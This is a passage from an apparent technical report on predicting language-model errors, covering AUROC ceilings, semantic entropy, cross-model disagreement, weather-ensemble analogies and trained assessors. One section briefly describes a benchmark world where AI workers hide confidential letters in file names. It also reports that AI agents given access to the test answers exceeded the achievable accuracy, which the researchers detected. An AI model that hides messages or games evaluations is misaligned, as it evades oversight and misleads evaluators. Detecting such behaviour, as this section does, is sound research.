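A similar calculation gives the highest possible AUROC for forecasts of right and wrong answers. Suppose a forecaster knows the exact chance of success for every query, and that the outcomes are independent. Take two queries at random, with chances p and q, where p is the larger. The forecaster ranks the first query higher. The outcomes agree with that ranking if the first succeeds and the second fails, which has probability p(1 − q), and contradict it with probability q(1 − p). The difference between these probabilities is p − q. Their sum, averaged over all pairs, is 2m(1 − m), where m is the system's average success rate. AUROC is the share of agreements among the pairs with one success and one failure, counting ties as half, so

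highest AUROC = 1/2 + D / [4m(1 − m)],

where D is the average difference between the chances of two randomly chosen queries.

The Brier score has a limit for the same reason. A forecaster who states every p exactly still has an expected score of p(1 − p) on each query. Averaged over all queries, this is m(1 − m) − V, where V is the variance of the chances. The highest possible skill against the base rate is therefore V / [m(1 − m)]. The table applies both formulas to four imaginary systems.

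| Chances of success | Average success rate | Highest AUROC | Best Brier score | Brier score of the base rate | Highest skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every query | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.95 for half, 0.65 for half | 80% | 0.73 | 0.1375 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 0.83 (5/6) | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 for four-fifths, 0 for the rest | 80% | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |

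The second system's score can be checked by counting. The system gets 95 of 100 easy queries right and 65 of 100 hard ones. Pairing each of its 160 successes with each of its 40 failures gives 6,400 pairs. In 3,325 of them, an easy success outranks a hard failure. Another 2,750 are ties within one group, which count as half. The total is 4,700 out of 6,400, or 0.73. The forecast is still useful, because a user who keeps only the easy queries cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%.

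Medical researchers encountered this ceiling when they began to score predictions of heart disease by AUROC, which they call the c statistic. Cook (2007), in *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction*, cites Diamond's result that a perfectly calibrated model can reach only 0.83 when risks are spread evenly, the same 5/6 as in the table. With an average ten-year risk of 10%, the ceiling is 0.63 if most people's risks are close to that average and 0.76 if they vary more. The ceiling can be high even when the outcome is rare. It was 0.89 in a population with an average risk of 2.5%, where one person in a hundred had a risk of at least 23%.

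Van Dalen (2026), in *Risk prediction for individual patients*, found the same pattern by simulating 100,000 people whose risks the forecaster knew exactly. AUROC was 0.67 when the risks formed a bell curve around 50%, and 0.93 when most people's risks were close to 0% or 100%. Spreading the risks evenly from 50% to 100%, instead of from 0% to 100%, lowered the ceiling from 0.83 to 0.72. If an AI system's chances of answering correctly were also spread evenly from 50% to 100% across queries, a perfect failure forecast would score only 0.72, which researchers often call mediocre.

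### Chance or missing information

These ceilings assume fixed chances of success, but a chance always depends on what the forecaster knows. Van Dalen argues that if a calibrated tool gives 100 patients a 25% risk each, a tool with an AUROC of 1 would have to be badly calibrated, since it would predict that all of them or none would fall ill. That is true only if no information could distinguish the 25 who will fall ill from the other 75. If a blood test could identify some of those 25, a new tool could give them higher risks and the other patients lower ones, which would raise the AUROC while keeping the tool calibrated.

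Cook distinguishes diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease or doesn't, from prognosis, where the outcome still depends partly on chance. UCSF's *Risk Predictions*, a course text, puts the highest obtainable AUROC at 1 for diagnosis and almost always below 1 for prediction. Forecasting a language model's failure can be either task. If the model samples its answers, a forecast made before it answers is a prognosis, because the sampling hasn't happened yet. Once the answer exists, it is already right or wrong, so the task is diagnosis, and a forecaster with enough knowledge could reach an AUROC of 1.

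Under greedy decoding, the query and the model essentially fix the outcome before the first token appears. Suppose the system with 95% success on easy queries and 65% on hard ones uses greedy decoding. It then gets the same 65 or so of the 100 hard queries right every time, and the rest wrong. A forecaster who knows only which queries are hard still scores 0.73, but the ceiling is now 1, and the whole shortfall comes from information the forecaster lacks. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for answers already given. When a fixed rule decides which answers are correct, a confidence score fails to separate right from wrong because it carries little information about correctness.

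Rounding still leaves a little randomness, because it can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B in five settings that differed only in the requests processed alongside it. The output was identical in four settings, but in the fifth, a batch of eight copies of the prompt, it first differed at token 58. One prompt is too few to estimate how often such changes happen. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

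Even a fair amount of such variation lowers the highest possible AUROC very little. Suppose a system always gets 75% of queries right and 15% wrong, while rounding makes the remaining 10% equally likely to be right or wrong. By the formula above, the highest possible AUROC is still 0.99. If a forecaster scores 0.75 on this system, rounding explains very little of the shortfall. Running every query several times would show how many outcomes change.

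Researchers often use settings close to greedy decoding when they evaluate failure forecasts. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), for example, generated the answers to be judged at a temperature of 0.1. If the only two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, a model sampling at 0.1 picks the first about a million times as often as the second. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, it still picks the less probable token 12% of the time. Chance can therefore affect a few close choices, but most of the outcome is fixed.

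Even when the answers are fixed, lucky guesses limit a forecaster who can tell only whether the model was guessing. Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question, and either knows the answer or picks an option at random. If it is right 70% of the time, it must know 60% of the answers and guess another 10% correctly. The forecaster can't separate those lucky guesses from the failures, so the highest possible AUROC is about 0.93. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) calculated such a ceiling for forecasts based on agreement among a model's answers. For all 16 combinations of model and test, even the upper end of the AUROC's 95% confidence interval was below the ceiling, so lucky guesses do not explain the whole shortfall from a perfect score. A forecaster who knew the subject better than the model could beat such a ceiling by recognising which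 guesses were right.

A poor accuracy-rejection curve can have several causes, which call for different remedies. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits the gap between a real curve and an ideal one into four parts: noise that no predictor could remove, errors from the model's limits, misranking by the confidence score, and variation from a finite sample. A better failure forecast can reduce the misranking, but it can't make the underlying model more accurate.

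### When the answer key is wrong

Mistakes in marking also lower the best possible score. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the answers with the correct ones. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, a forecaster knows every outcome, and the marker gets a random 5% of cases wrong. Of every 1,000 answers, the marker will correctly fail 95 and wrongly fail 45, so almost a third of the recorded failures are really successes. The perfect forecaster's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.84. For a system that is right 60% of the time, the same error rate lowers it only to 0.95. Random marking errors therefore lower the score more when failures are rare, which is also when users most want to find them. Errors that are not random can distort the score in either direction. For instance, a marker that tends to accept confident wrong answers would make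 the model's confidence look more reliable than it is.

Researchers can avoid the problem by building a test in which they know the true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) uses three simulated worlds, about peer review, loan defaults and secret messages between AI systems. A fixed rule determines each outcome from a set of factors, but the model reads a memo that reveals only some of them. Summing over all possible values of the hidden factors, weighted by their probabilities, gives the exact chance of each outcome.

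In the world of secret messages, an AI worker may hide a confidential letter at a certain position in a file name. It does so half the time, and any letter it doesn't place deliberately is random. If the memo gives the confidential letter and the file name has that letter at the right position, the chance that the worker put it there deliberately is 26/27, or 96%, because an accidental match has a probability of 1 in 26. If the memo only lists eight possible letters and the file name has one of them there, the chance falls to 26/34, or 76%, because the memo contains less information, even though the world is no more random. In the other two worlds, the researchers can also add a random adjustment that is left out of every memo, so they can vary missing information and irreducible chance separately.

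Knowing the best achievable accuracy can also expose cheating. Dai and colleagues gave some AI agents access to the test answers, which let them reach up to 100% accuracy, more than the information in the memos allows. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, the agents' average accuracy fell below the best achievable. For methods without access to the answers, the gap between actual and best achievable accuracy in the peer-review and loan worlds was largest where the memos were most informative.

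Outside simulations, an analyst can estimate the chance of success by running each query many times, but noise in the estimates raises the apparent ceiling. If every query has a true chance of 0.8, no forecast can score above an AUROC of 0.5. With ten runs per query, though, some queries will succeed ten times and others six, and putting these frequencies into the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.72. It is safer to estimate the chances from some runs and test them on others, which in this example would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

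### Scoring a forecast against its ceiling

Hopson's 2014 paper, *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship*, recommends checking first whether spread varies enough to be worth computing, and then whether error follows it as closely as it could. The first check uses the quantity g in the formula for the correlation. When g is close to 1, the spread hardly changes, and a fixed error estimate would do almost as well. The second check compares the correlation with its ceiling.

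Hopson and colleagues had earlier shown how to find the ceiling without assuming a particular distribution. They picked one ensemble member at random, treated it as the real outcome, and measured the correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error against that member. For ECMWF rainfall forecasts over the Brahmaputra basin, at four lead times from one to ten days, the actual correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.41 and the ceilings from 0.49 to 0.68. Two of the lead times had similar correlations, 0.33 and 0.36, but their ceilings were 0.68 and 0.49, so the first achieved 49% of what was possible and the second 73%.

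Reaching a high share of the ceiling does not prove that an ensemble is worth running. Hopson and colleagues also built a simple statistical model in which the expected error depended only on the amount of rain forecast. When they grouped forecasts with similar spreads and compared average errors, the simple model did slightly better than the ensemble's spread at short lead times and slightly worse at long ones.

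Grimit and Mass suggested forecasting the whole distribution of errors instead. The forecaster sorts past forecasts into groups by spread, finds the group that matches today's spread, and uses the errors in that group as the forecast. Grouping averages out the luck in individual errors. In *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble*, Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues simulated 100,000 forecasts from a perfect 20-member ensemble and sorted them into groups of 1,000. Differences in average squared spread explained 94% of the differences in error variance between groups. However, the sampling noise of such a small ensemble lowered the slope of error variance against average squared spread to 0.71, and it took more than 200 members to bring the slope close to 1. Spaeth and Roberts showed that an analyst can calculate the expected drop in slope from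 the ensemble, without any observations.

Real ensembles have faults that past errors can correct. In the 2004 thesis *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles*, Grimit tested the method on 361 forecasts of wind and temperature near the ground. The ensemble's own distribution was biased and poorly calibrated, so the past errors in each spread group gave better forecasts, though this advantage shrinks as ensembles improve.

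The best measure of spread depends on what the user counts as a failure. Grimit and Mass set two tasks in their simulation, which used a perfect 50-member ensemble with b at 0.5. One was to predict the distribution of the error in degrees, and the other was to predict success, meaning that the outcome fell in the same one of ten equally common categories as the ensemble's forecast. They compared the ensemble's full distribution with three ways of grouping past forecasts: by the variance of the members, by the modal frequency (the share of members in the fullest category), and by the entropy, −Σ f log₂ f, where f is the share of members in each category. Entropy is zero when all members fall in one category and highest when they are spread evenly over the categories. Both columns of the table give skill scores against the long-term average.

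| Predictor | Skill at predicting the size of the error | Skill at predicting success (Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble distribution | 0.060 | 0.164 |
| Variance | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Modal frequency | 0.012 | 0.103 |
| Entropy | 0.017 | 0.095 |

Of the three simple measures, variance was the best at predicting the size of the error but the worst at predicting success, where modal frequency had about four times its skill. Variance doesn't depend on the category boundaries. If fifty ensemble members lie close together but straddle a boundary, their variance is small, yet the forecast has only about an even chance of landing in the right category. Modal frequency and entropy both reflect the split. Even the full distribution of this perfect ensemble had a Brier skill of 0.164, so a real forecaster who scored 0.10 on the same task would be doing well.

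Answers to factual questions also fall into categories, and wrong answers usually have no meaningful numerical distance between them. Counting the sampled answers in each category, as semantic entropy does, therefore suits language models better than measuring variance. Grimit and Mass warn that such counts are sensitive to ensemble size. With five sampled answers, for example, the share in the largest category can take only five values, from 0.2 to 1, which means many queries with different chances of success will receive the same forecast.

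## Disagreement among a language model's sampled answers

Disagreement among a language model's sampled answers is its closest equivalent to ensemble spread. A user asks the same question several times with sampling switched on and measures how much the answers differ. Greater disagreement suggests that an answer is more likely to be wrong. The method doesn't require graded past answers or access to the model's activations, so it works even with a system that returns only text.

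### Turning ten answers into a number

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and says Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The simplest measure is the share of samples that give the most common answer, here 0.6. Grimit and Mass's modal frequency is the same measure applied to categories of weather.

This share ignores how the other four answers divide up, whereas semantic entropy takes every group into account. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it as a procedure with three steps:

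1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy of those probabilities.

For the second step, software checks whether each of two answers entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A general-purpose language model can make this judgement, and so can a smaller model trained for it. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" all fall into one group. For the third step, the simplest estimate of a group's probability is its share of the samples, which gives

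−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 = 1.295 bits.

A program that can read the model's token probabilities has another way to estimate the groups' probabilities. It computes the probability of each sampled answer and adds up those of the different answers in a group. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, gives this version as

−Σ (group's share of the samples) × log (group's summed probability).

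If the sums are 0.5 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.05 for Melbourne, the result is 1.73 bits. The three sums add up to less than 1 because ten samples do not cover everything the model could have written.

Without the grouping step, entropy would mostly measure differences in wording. If ten answers all named Canberra but each was worded differently, the entropy over exact wordings would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples, while the semantic entropy would be zero. But the grouping can be wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The software put them in separate groups, so a consistent and correct model appeared uncertain.

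Another family of measures scores the similarity of every pair of answers from 0 to 1 instead of sorting answers into strict groups. One of them, the degree measure (Deg), is one minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. If three groups contain 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers, and similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, Deg is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random disagree. Deg is the closest of all these measures to ensemble spread. The variance of an ensemble is half the average squared difference between pairs of members, and Deg replaces the squared difference with a difference in meaning.

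| How ten samples divide | Share of the most common answer | Semantic entropy (bits) | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.77 | 0.60 |
| Ten different answers | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.90 |

None of these numbers is the probability that an answer is correct. A share of 0.6 estimates how often the model would repeat the answer, and only a record of past outcomes can show how often such answers are correct. The estimate is also rough. If a model's true chance of answering Canberra is 0.6, about 90% of ten-sample sets will contain between four and eight Canberra answers.

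### Token probabilities from a single answer

Using the probabilities that the model computed while writing one answer takes less computation than sampling several answers. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The sequence probability is their product, 0.36. Long answers have low products simply because they contain more tokens. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 1.41 here. Higher perplexity means more uncertainty.

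Mean token entropy also depends on the probabilities of the tokens that the model didn't pick. If the picked token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit when a single other token has the remaining 0.5, and 3.8 bits when fifty other tokens have 0.01 each. The measure averages this entropy over all positions in the answer.

These measures need no extra answers, but they combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may name Canberra as Australia's capital every time and still give each sentence a low probability, because it can phrase the answer in many ways. The measures also require access to token probabilities, which some providers withhold. *Why Don't You Know?* could not apply them to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 for this reason.

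### How well disagreement predicts errors

The best-known early test of semantic entropy is Farquhar and colleagues' study in *Nature*. They asked six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families questions from five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and arithmetic problems. They computed the entropy from ten sampled answers per question. Over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

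The study aimed to detect a subset of errors that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random draw would change them. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The AUROCs count all errors, including consistent ones that the method cannot detect, so the high scores suggest that arbitrary errors were common in those models, all of which are now several generations old.

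Recent comparisons show a less uniform advantage. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on trivia questions, school mathematics and short programming tasks. Deg and EigV, a related measure that works like a soft count of the groups, performed best on average across seven scores and four small open models that answered without written reasoning. However, results differed greatly between models, as the AUROCs below show. The researchers could not compute two of the measures for DeepSeek-V3 because they used it through an interface that returned only text.

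| Model | Sequence probability, trivia | Semantic entropy, trivia | Deg, trivia | Deg, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On the Llama models, several samples predict errors far better than the probability of one answer. On Qwen3-4B, the probability of one answer predicts errors better, even though it takes less computation. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the five models, has the lowest trivia score, perhaps because its samples mostly agree even when they are wrong. Deg performs poorly on programming for every model. One likely reason is that it relies on a tool for comparing sentences, which can't detect whether two programs do the same thing regardless of how similar they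 look. The programming set has only 164 problems, so small differences in that column mean little.

When Qwen3-1.7B reasoned in writing before answering, the AUROC of Deg rose from 0.70 to 0.84 on trivia and from 0.46 to 0.88 in mathematics. The AUROC of sequence probability on trivia rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. Part of Deg's gain in mathematics reflects the model's own improvement. The model solved only about 2% of the problems without reasoning, which left few successes to rank, and about 70% with it.

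### Questions with several answers or several meanings

Disagreement is a sign of error only if the question has one right answer. A model asked to "Name an animal that lives in the desert" may spread its samples evenly over five desert animals. The semantic entropy of its answers is then 2.3 bits, well above that of the Canberra example, although every answer is correct. Ambiguous questions cause the opposite problem, in which the samples agree but may be wrong. A model asked "When was that building constructed?" may give the date of one particular building every time, although the question doesn't specify which building is meant.

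*Why Don't You Know?* measured both effects with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has a single right answer, the second accepts any of several, and the third is ambiguous because it leaves out a detail needed to answer it. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked and often rewrote them. The study applied 16 methods to five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. A response to an ambiguous question counted as successful only if it asked for clarification or pointed out the problem, and no model did so more than 3.5% of the time. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models. Its last column mixes single-answer questions with ambiguous ones.

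| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Deg | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Semantic density | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Semantic density combines token probabilities with sampling. It measures how much of the samples' probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the main answer. It was the best method on ordinary questions but not on the other two kinds. Adding ambiguous questions lowered the AUROC in 79 of the 80 combinations of method and model. The exception, sequence probability on GPT-4.1, rose only from 0.722 to 0.729. GPT-4.1 got only 28 of the single-answer questions wrong, so its scores on those questions are less certain than the others.

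Questions with several right answers weakened semantic entropy most on the larger models. Its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 on Llama-3.3-70B, but rose slightly, from 0.807 to 0.813, on Llama-3.1-8B. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, while a large model has learned several and varies its answers. If so, semantic entropy wrongly marks the larger model as likely to fail when it varies among right answers.

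The problem persisted in the study's smaller test of newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. The test used a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 1 means rejecting every wrong answer before any correct one. On GPT-5.6, Deg scored 0.62 on single-answer questions, 0.18 on those with several answers and 0.20 on the mixture with ambiguous ones.

In the first column of the table, semantic entropy beats sequence probability by only 0.015, whereas in the 2024 study it beat ungrouped entropy by 0.10. The two baselines differ, and models in the 2026 study were told to keep their answers short. Short answers can be worded in fewer ways, so grouping them by meaning corrects less.

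### When every sample is wrong in the same way

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten samples. The most common answer then has a share of 1 and the semantic entropy is zero, just as when all ten samples give the correct answer. Taking a hundred samples would not help, because more samples only give a better estimate of what the model tends to answer. Weather ensembles have the same weakness when all their members share an error in the weather model.

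Consistent errors limit how well any measure of disagreement can predict failure. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are as consistent as its right ones. The measure can distinguish that half from right answers no better than chance, so even if it detects the other half perfectly, its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. In general, if a share c of the errors is indistinguishable from right answers, the maximum AUROC is 1 − c/2.

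A model can give consistent answers even when its internal state shows signs of uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. Its sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. One example can't show how often this happens.

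### What sampling varies and what a weather ensemble varies

Sampling a model's answers is less like running a weather ensemble than the similar arithmetic suggests. The members of ECMWF's ensemble start from different possible states of the atmosphere. Temperature sampling keeps the question and the model the same and varies only the random draw that picks each token, although each token affects everything generated after it.

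Ou and colleagues separate four sources of variation in a language model's output: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure that picks tokens. Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish between resampling inputs, parameters and outputs. These categories correspond roughly to the weather methods.

| What varies | In weather forecasting | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
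| The input | Altered starting conditions | Rephrased questions |
| Random choices during the run | Random changes to the model's physics | Temperature sampling |
| The model | Forecasts from several centres | Answers from several models |

Repeatedly sampling a language model's answers resembles running the AI weather ensemble that started from HealDA's single estimate of the atmosphere. The ensemble's members differed only through randomness inside the model, so they left out uncertainty about the present weather. Repeated sampling likewise leaves out uncertainty about what an ambiguous question means.

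Weather forecasters can match the size of their alterations to the likely error in measurements of the atmosphere, but no measurement determines the right temperature for a language model. If a model has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the chance that two samples disagree is 0.32 at that temperature, 0.11 at temperature 0.5 and 0.44 at temperature 2. The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, so a disagreement threshold chosen at one temperature is unreliable at another.

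A language model would be like a perfect ensemble if the answers that made up 60% of its samples were right 60% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Training may bring a model close to this on some kinds of question, but sampling does not ensure it.

### Asking other models, or asking differently

Different models are less likely to share a particular false belief, so one remedy is to compare a model's answers with those of other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, first measure the model's disagreement with itself in the same way as Deg. They then measure how much its answers differ on average from the other models' answers, and call this total uncertainty. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the uncertainty that self-comparison misses. If a model always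 answers Sydney, its disagreement with itself is 0. If two other models always answer Canberra, a third Melbourne and a fourth Sydney, its average disagreement with them is 0.75.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers on ten tasks. For a fair comparison, they used ten answers in both conditions, either all from one model or two from each of the five. Comparing across models raised the average AUROC on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), 0.14 on conversational questions and 0.13 on translation from German. The gains were smaller on mathematics, questions about scientific papers and a test of common misconceptions. The last result is disappointing because misconceptions are the kind of error this method should catch. The researchers attribute the small gains to the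 many valid or differently worded answers that these tasks allow.

The method did help when a model's sampled answers agreed most with each other. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within a model, wrong answers showed significantly more disagreement across models than right ones. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4o's disagreement with itself predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's with 0.53, close to guessing. Including other models raised these to 0.70 and 0.58.

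Total uncertainty's advantage over self-comparison is smaller than the AUROCs suggest for a user who rejects the riskiest answers. On HotpotQA, rejecting the riskiest fifth of answers left the rest 69.2% accurate with total uncertainty and 66.2% accurate with self-comparison. On the misconceptions test, total uncertainty did worse, with 73.0% accuracy against 75.0% for self-comparison.

Comparing answers from several language models is most like the "poor person's" ensemble in weather forecasting. In both cases, using several models reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. Language models trained on similar text can repeat the same false claim, so their agreement can be misleading. They can also disagree with a correct answer because they don't know it themselves. Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement predicted errors best on tasks where the models tended to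 succeed on the same questions, and worst where they succeeded on different ones.

Rephrasing the question is closer to altering the starting conditions. If "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's seat of government?" get different answers, the model's first answer may have depended on the wording. Ou and colleagues list five methods that vary the input as well as the sampling, but their benchmark included none of them, so it doesn't measure how much rephrasing adds. In principle, rephrasing should expose answers that depend on wording, but not a false belief that the model holds however the question is put. It also can't supply a detail that every version of the question leaves out.

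### Long answers, claim by claim

Whole biographies or reports are hard to compare, because two samples can both be accurate and cover different things. Farquhar and colleagues therefore took GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim. They averaged the entropy across each claim's questions to get its uncertainty score. These scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

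Asking separate questions can also expose errors that comparing whole answers can miss. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then makes up other details to match. Several sampled biographies resemble one another, so the account seems reliable. But when asked only about the person's profession, in a new session without the biography, the model gave inconsistent answers. Later sentences in a biography tend to stay consistent with an earlier mistake, which can't influence the answer when the question is asked separately.

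Their method asks up to three such questions per claim and estimates how often the answers contradict the claim or earlier ones. The claim's faithfulness is one minus that proportion. Low faithfulness also raises the uncertainty of later claims in the same answer, with a smaller effect on claims further away. Average faithfulness ranged from 0.68 for a Mistral model to 0.93 for GPT-4o on biographies of mostly lesser-known people, and from 0.91 to 0.97 on better-known topics. Fan and colleagues combine this check with a count of how many other sampled answers support each claim. On the biographies, the count alone beat perplexity and token entropy for all five models whose token probabilities were available.

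### The cost of extra answers

Sampling ten answers requires the model to generate about ten times as much text as sampling one, though a provider can generate them at the same time to reduce the wait. Grouping the answers adds more work, since checking every pair of ten answers in both directions takes 90 judgements. Comparing several models need not require more answers, as Hamidieh and colleagues showed by using equal budgets, but someone has to run or pay for every model. Scoring a long answer claim by claim takes the most work. With 20 claims, three questions per claim and three answers per question, the model has to write 180 short answers to check one long answer.

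Whether the extra samples are worth the computation depends on the model and the task. In *Why Don't You Know?*, semantic entropy's AUROC on short factual answers was only 0.015 higher than that of sequence probability, which takes almost no computation beyond generating the first answer. In Ou and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.2-3B on trivia, the gain was more than 0.2. Users could find out which case applies to them by comparing the two methods on a few hundred graded questions of the kind they intend to ask.

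## Assessors trained on past successes and failures

Graded answers can show which measure of disagreement works best, but a predictor can also be trained on them to forecast failures on new queries from what past failures had in common. Weather forecasters ran such a predictor every day from 1990, and it had several of the problems that similar predictors for language models have today.

### Predicting each day's forecast skill from 1990

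The NMC, the US weather centre, wanted to tell its forecasters how good each day's forecast was likely to be in each part of the world. Wobus and Kalnay measured skill by the anomaly correlation. They subtracted the normal values for the time of year from both the forecast and the actual patterns of 500 hPa height over a region, then correlated the results. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists generally regard 0.6 as the lowest useful score.

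The prediction used three numbers. Agreement was the average anomaly correlation between the NMC's forecast and four others: the latest British, Japanese and ECMWF forecasts, and an average of the NMC's own last two. Anomaly size was how far the forecast pattern departed from normal, in units of 100 metres. Persistence was the correlation between the forecast and the weather at its start. Each day, software used the previous 60 days of results to fit a new regression for each region and lead time, keeping only the predictors that added information. The software kept agreement more than 95% of the time, anomaly size about 70% and persistence about 45%.

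For forecasts of North America 3.5 days ahead, the average equation in spring 1993 was

predicted skill = 0.66 × agreement + 0.12 × anomaly size + 0.06 × persistence + 0.08.

With that season's average values, it gives

0.66 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.29 + 0.08 = 0.76.

If agreement had fallen from 0.83 to 0.53 on some day and nothing else had changed, the prediction would have dropped to 0.56, just below the useful limit.

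Anomaly size matters because an error of a given size can hide a weak weather pattern but not a strong one. The NMC's forecast of 8 March 1993 for 13 March had errors of similar size over North America and Japan. A historic blizzard was about to strike the American east coast, and the forecast still captured the pattern there because it was so strong. Over Japan, where the pattern was weak, the forecast got the general flow wrong. The system correctly predicted high skill for North America and low skill for Japan.

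The table shows how well predicted skill correlated with actual skill over the whole of that spring.

| Region | 3.5 days ahead | 5.5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Japan | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Europe | 0.48 | 0.34 |

From many such comparisons, Wobus and Kalnay judged that a correlation above 0.6 was probably good enough to track day-to-day changes in forecast skill. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the predictions were useful mainly for slower changes. Correlations were lowest for Europe, probably because forecasts there were more consistently good, which left less variation to predict. Averaged over a year and all northern mid-latitude regions, the correlation fell from 0.65 at 1.5 days to 0.45 at 5.5 days. These figures come from days not used to fit the regression. Correlations on the training days were 10% to 15% higher, so they overstated how well the system would predict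 skill on new days.

Training periods of 60 days worked better than 30 and at least as well as 90. With periods of 30 to 45 days, large errors were more frequent when the weather changed from one regime to another, particularly in the tropics. A short period may contain only the old regime, whose relationships may not hold in the new one. But a shorter period lets the predictions adapt quickly when the forecasting system itself changes. On 25 June 1991, the NMC replaced its method of estimating the present state of the atmosphere. The correlation in the tropics was lower that summer than in any of the next seven seasons. Wobus and Kalnay attributed this partly to the change itself and partly to training periods that mixed forecasts from before and after it.

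### What an assessor is and how to build one

Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, introduced the term "assessor" for a model that learns from test results in this way. They write it as R̂(r | π, μ), an estimate of the probability of result r, given a description π of the system and a description μ of the problem. They proposed that every AI system in use should have its own assessor. The assessors in this section work from the query alone, whereas the NMC's predictor needed the finished forecast to compute agreement.

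Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the system on many questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Turn the text of each question into numbers.
3. Fit a classifier that estimates the chance of success from those numbers.
4. Test the classifier on questions that played no part in fitting it.

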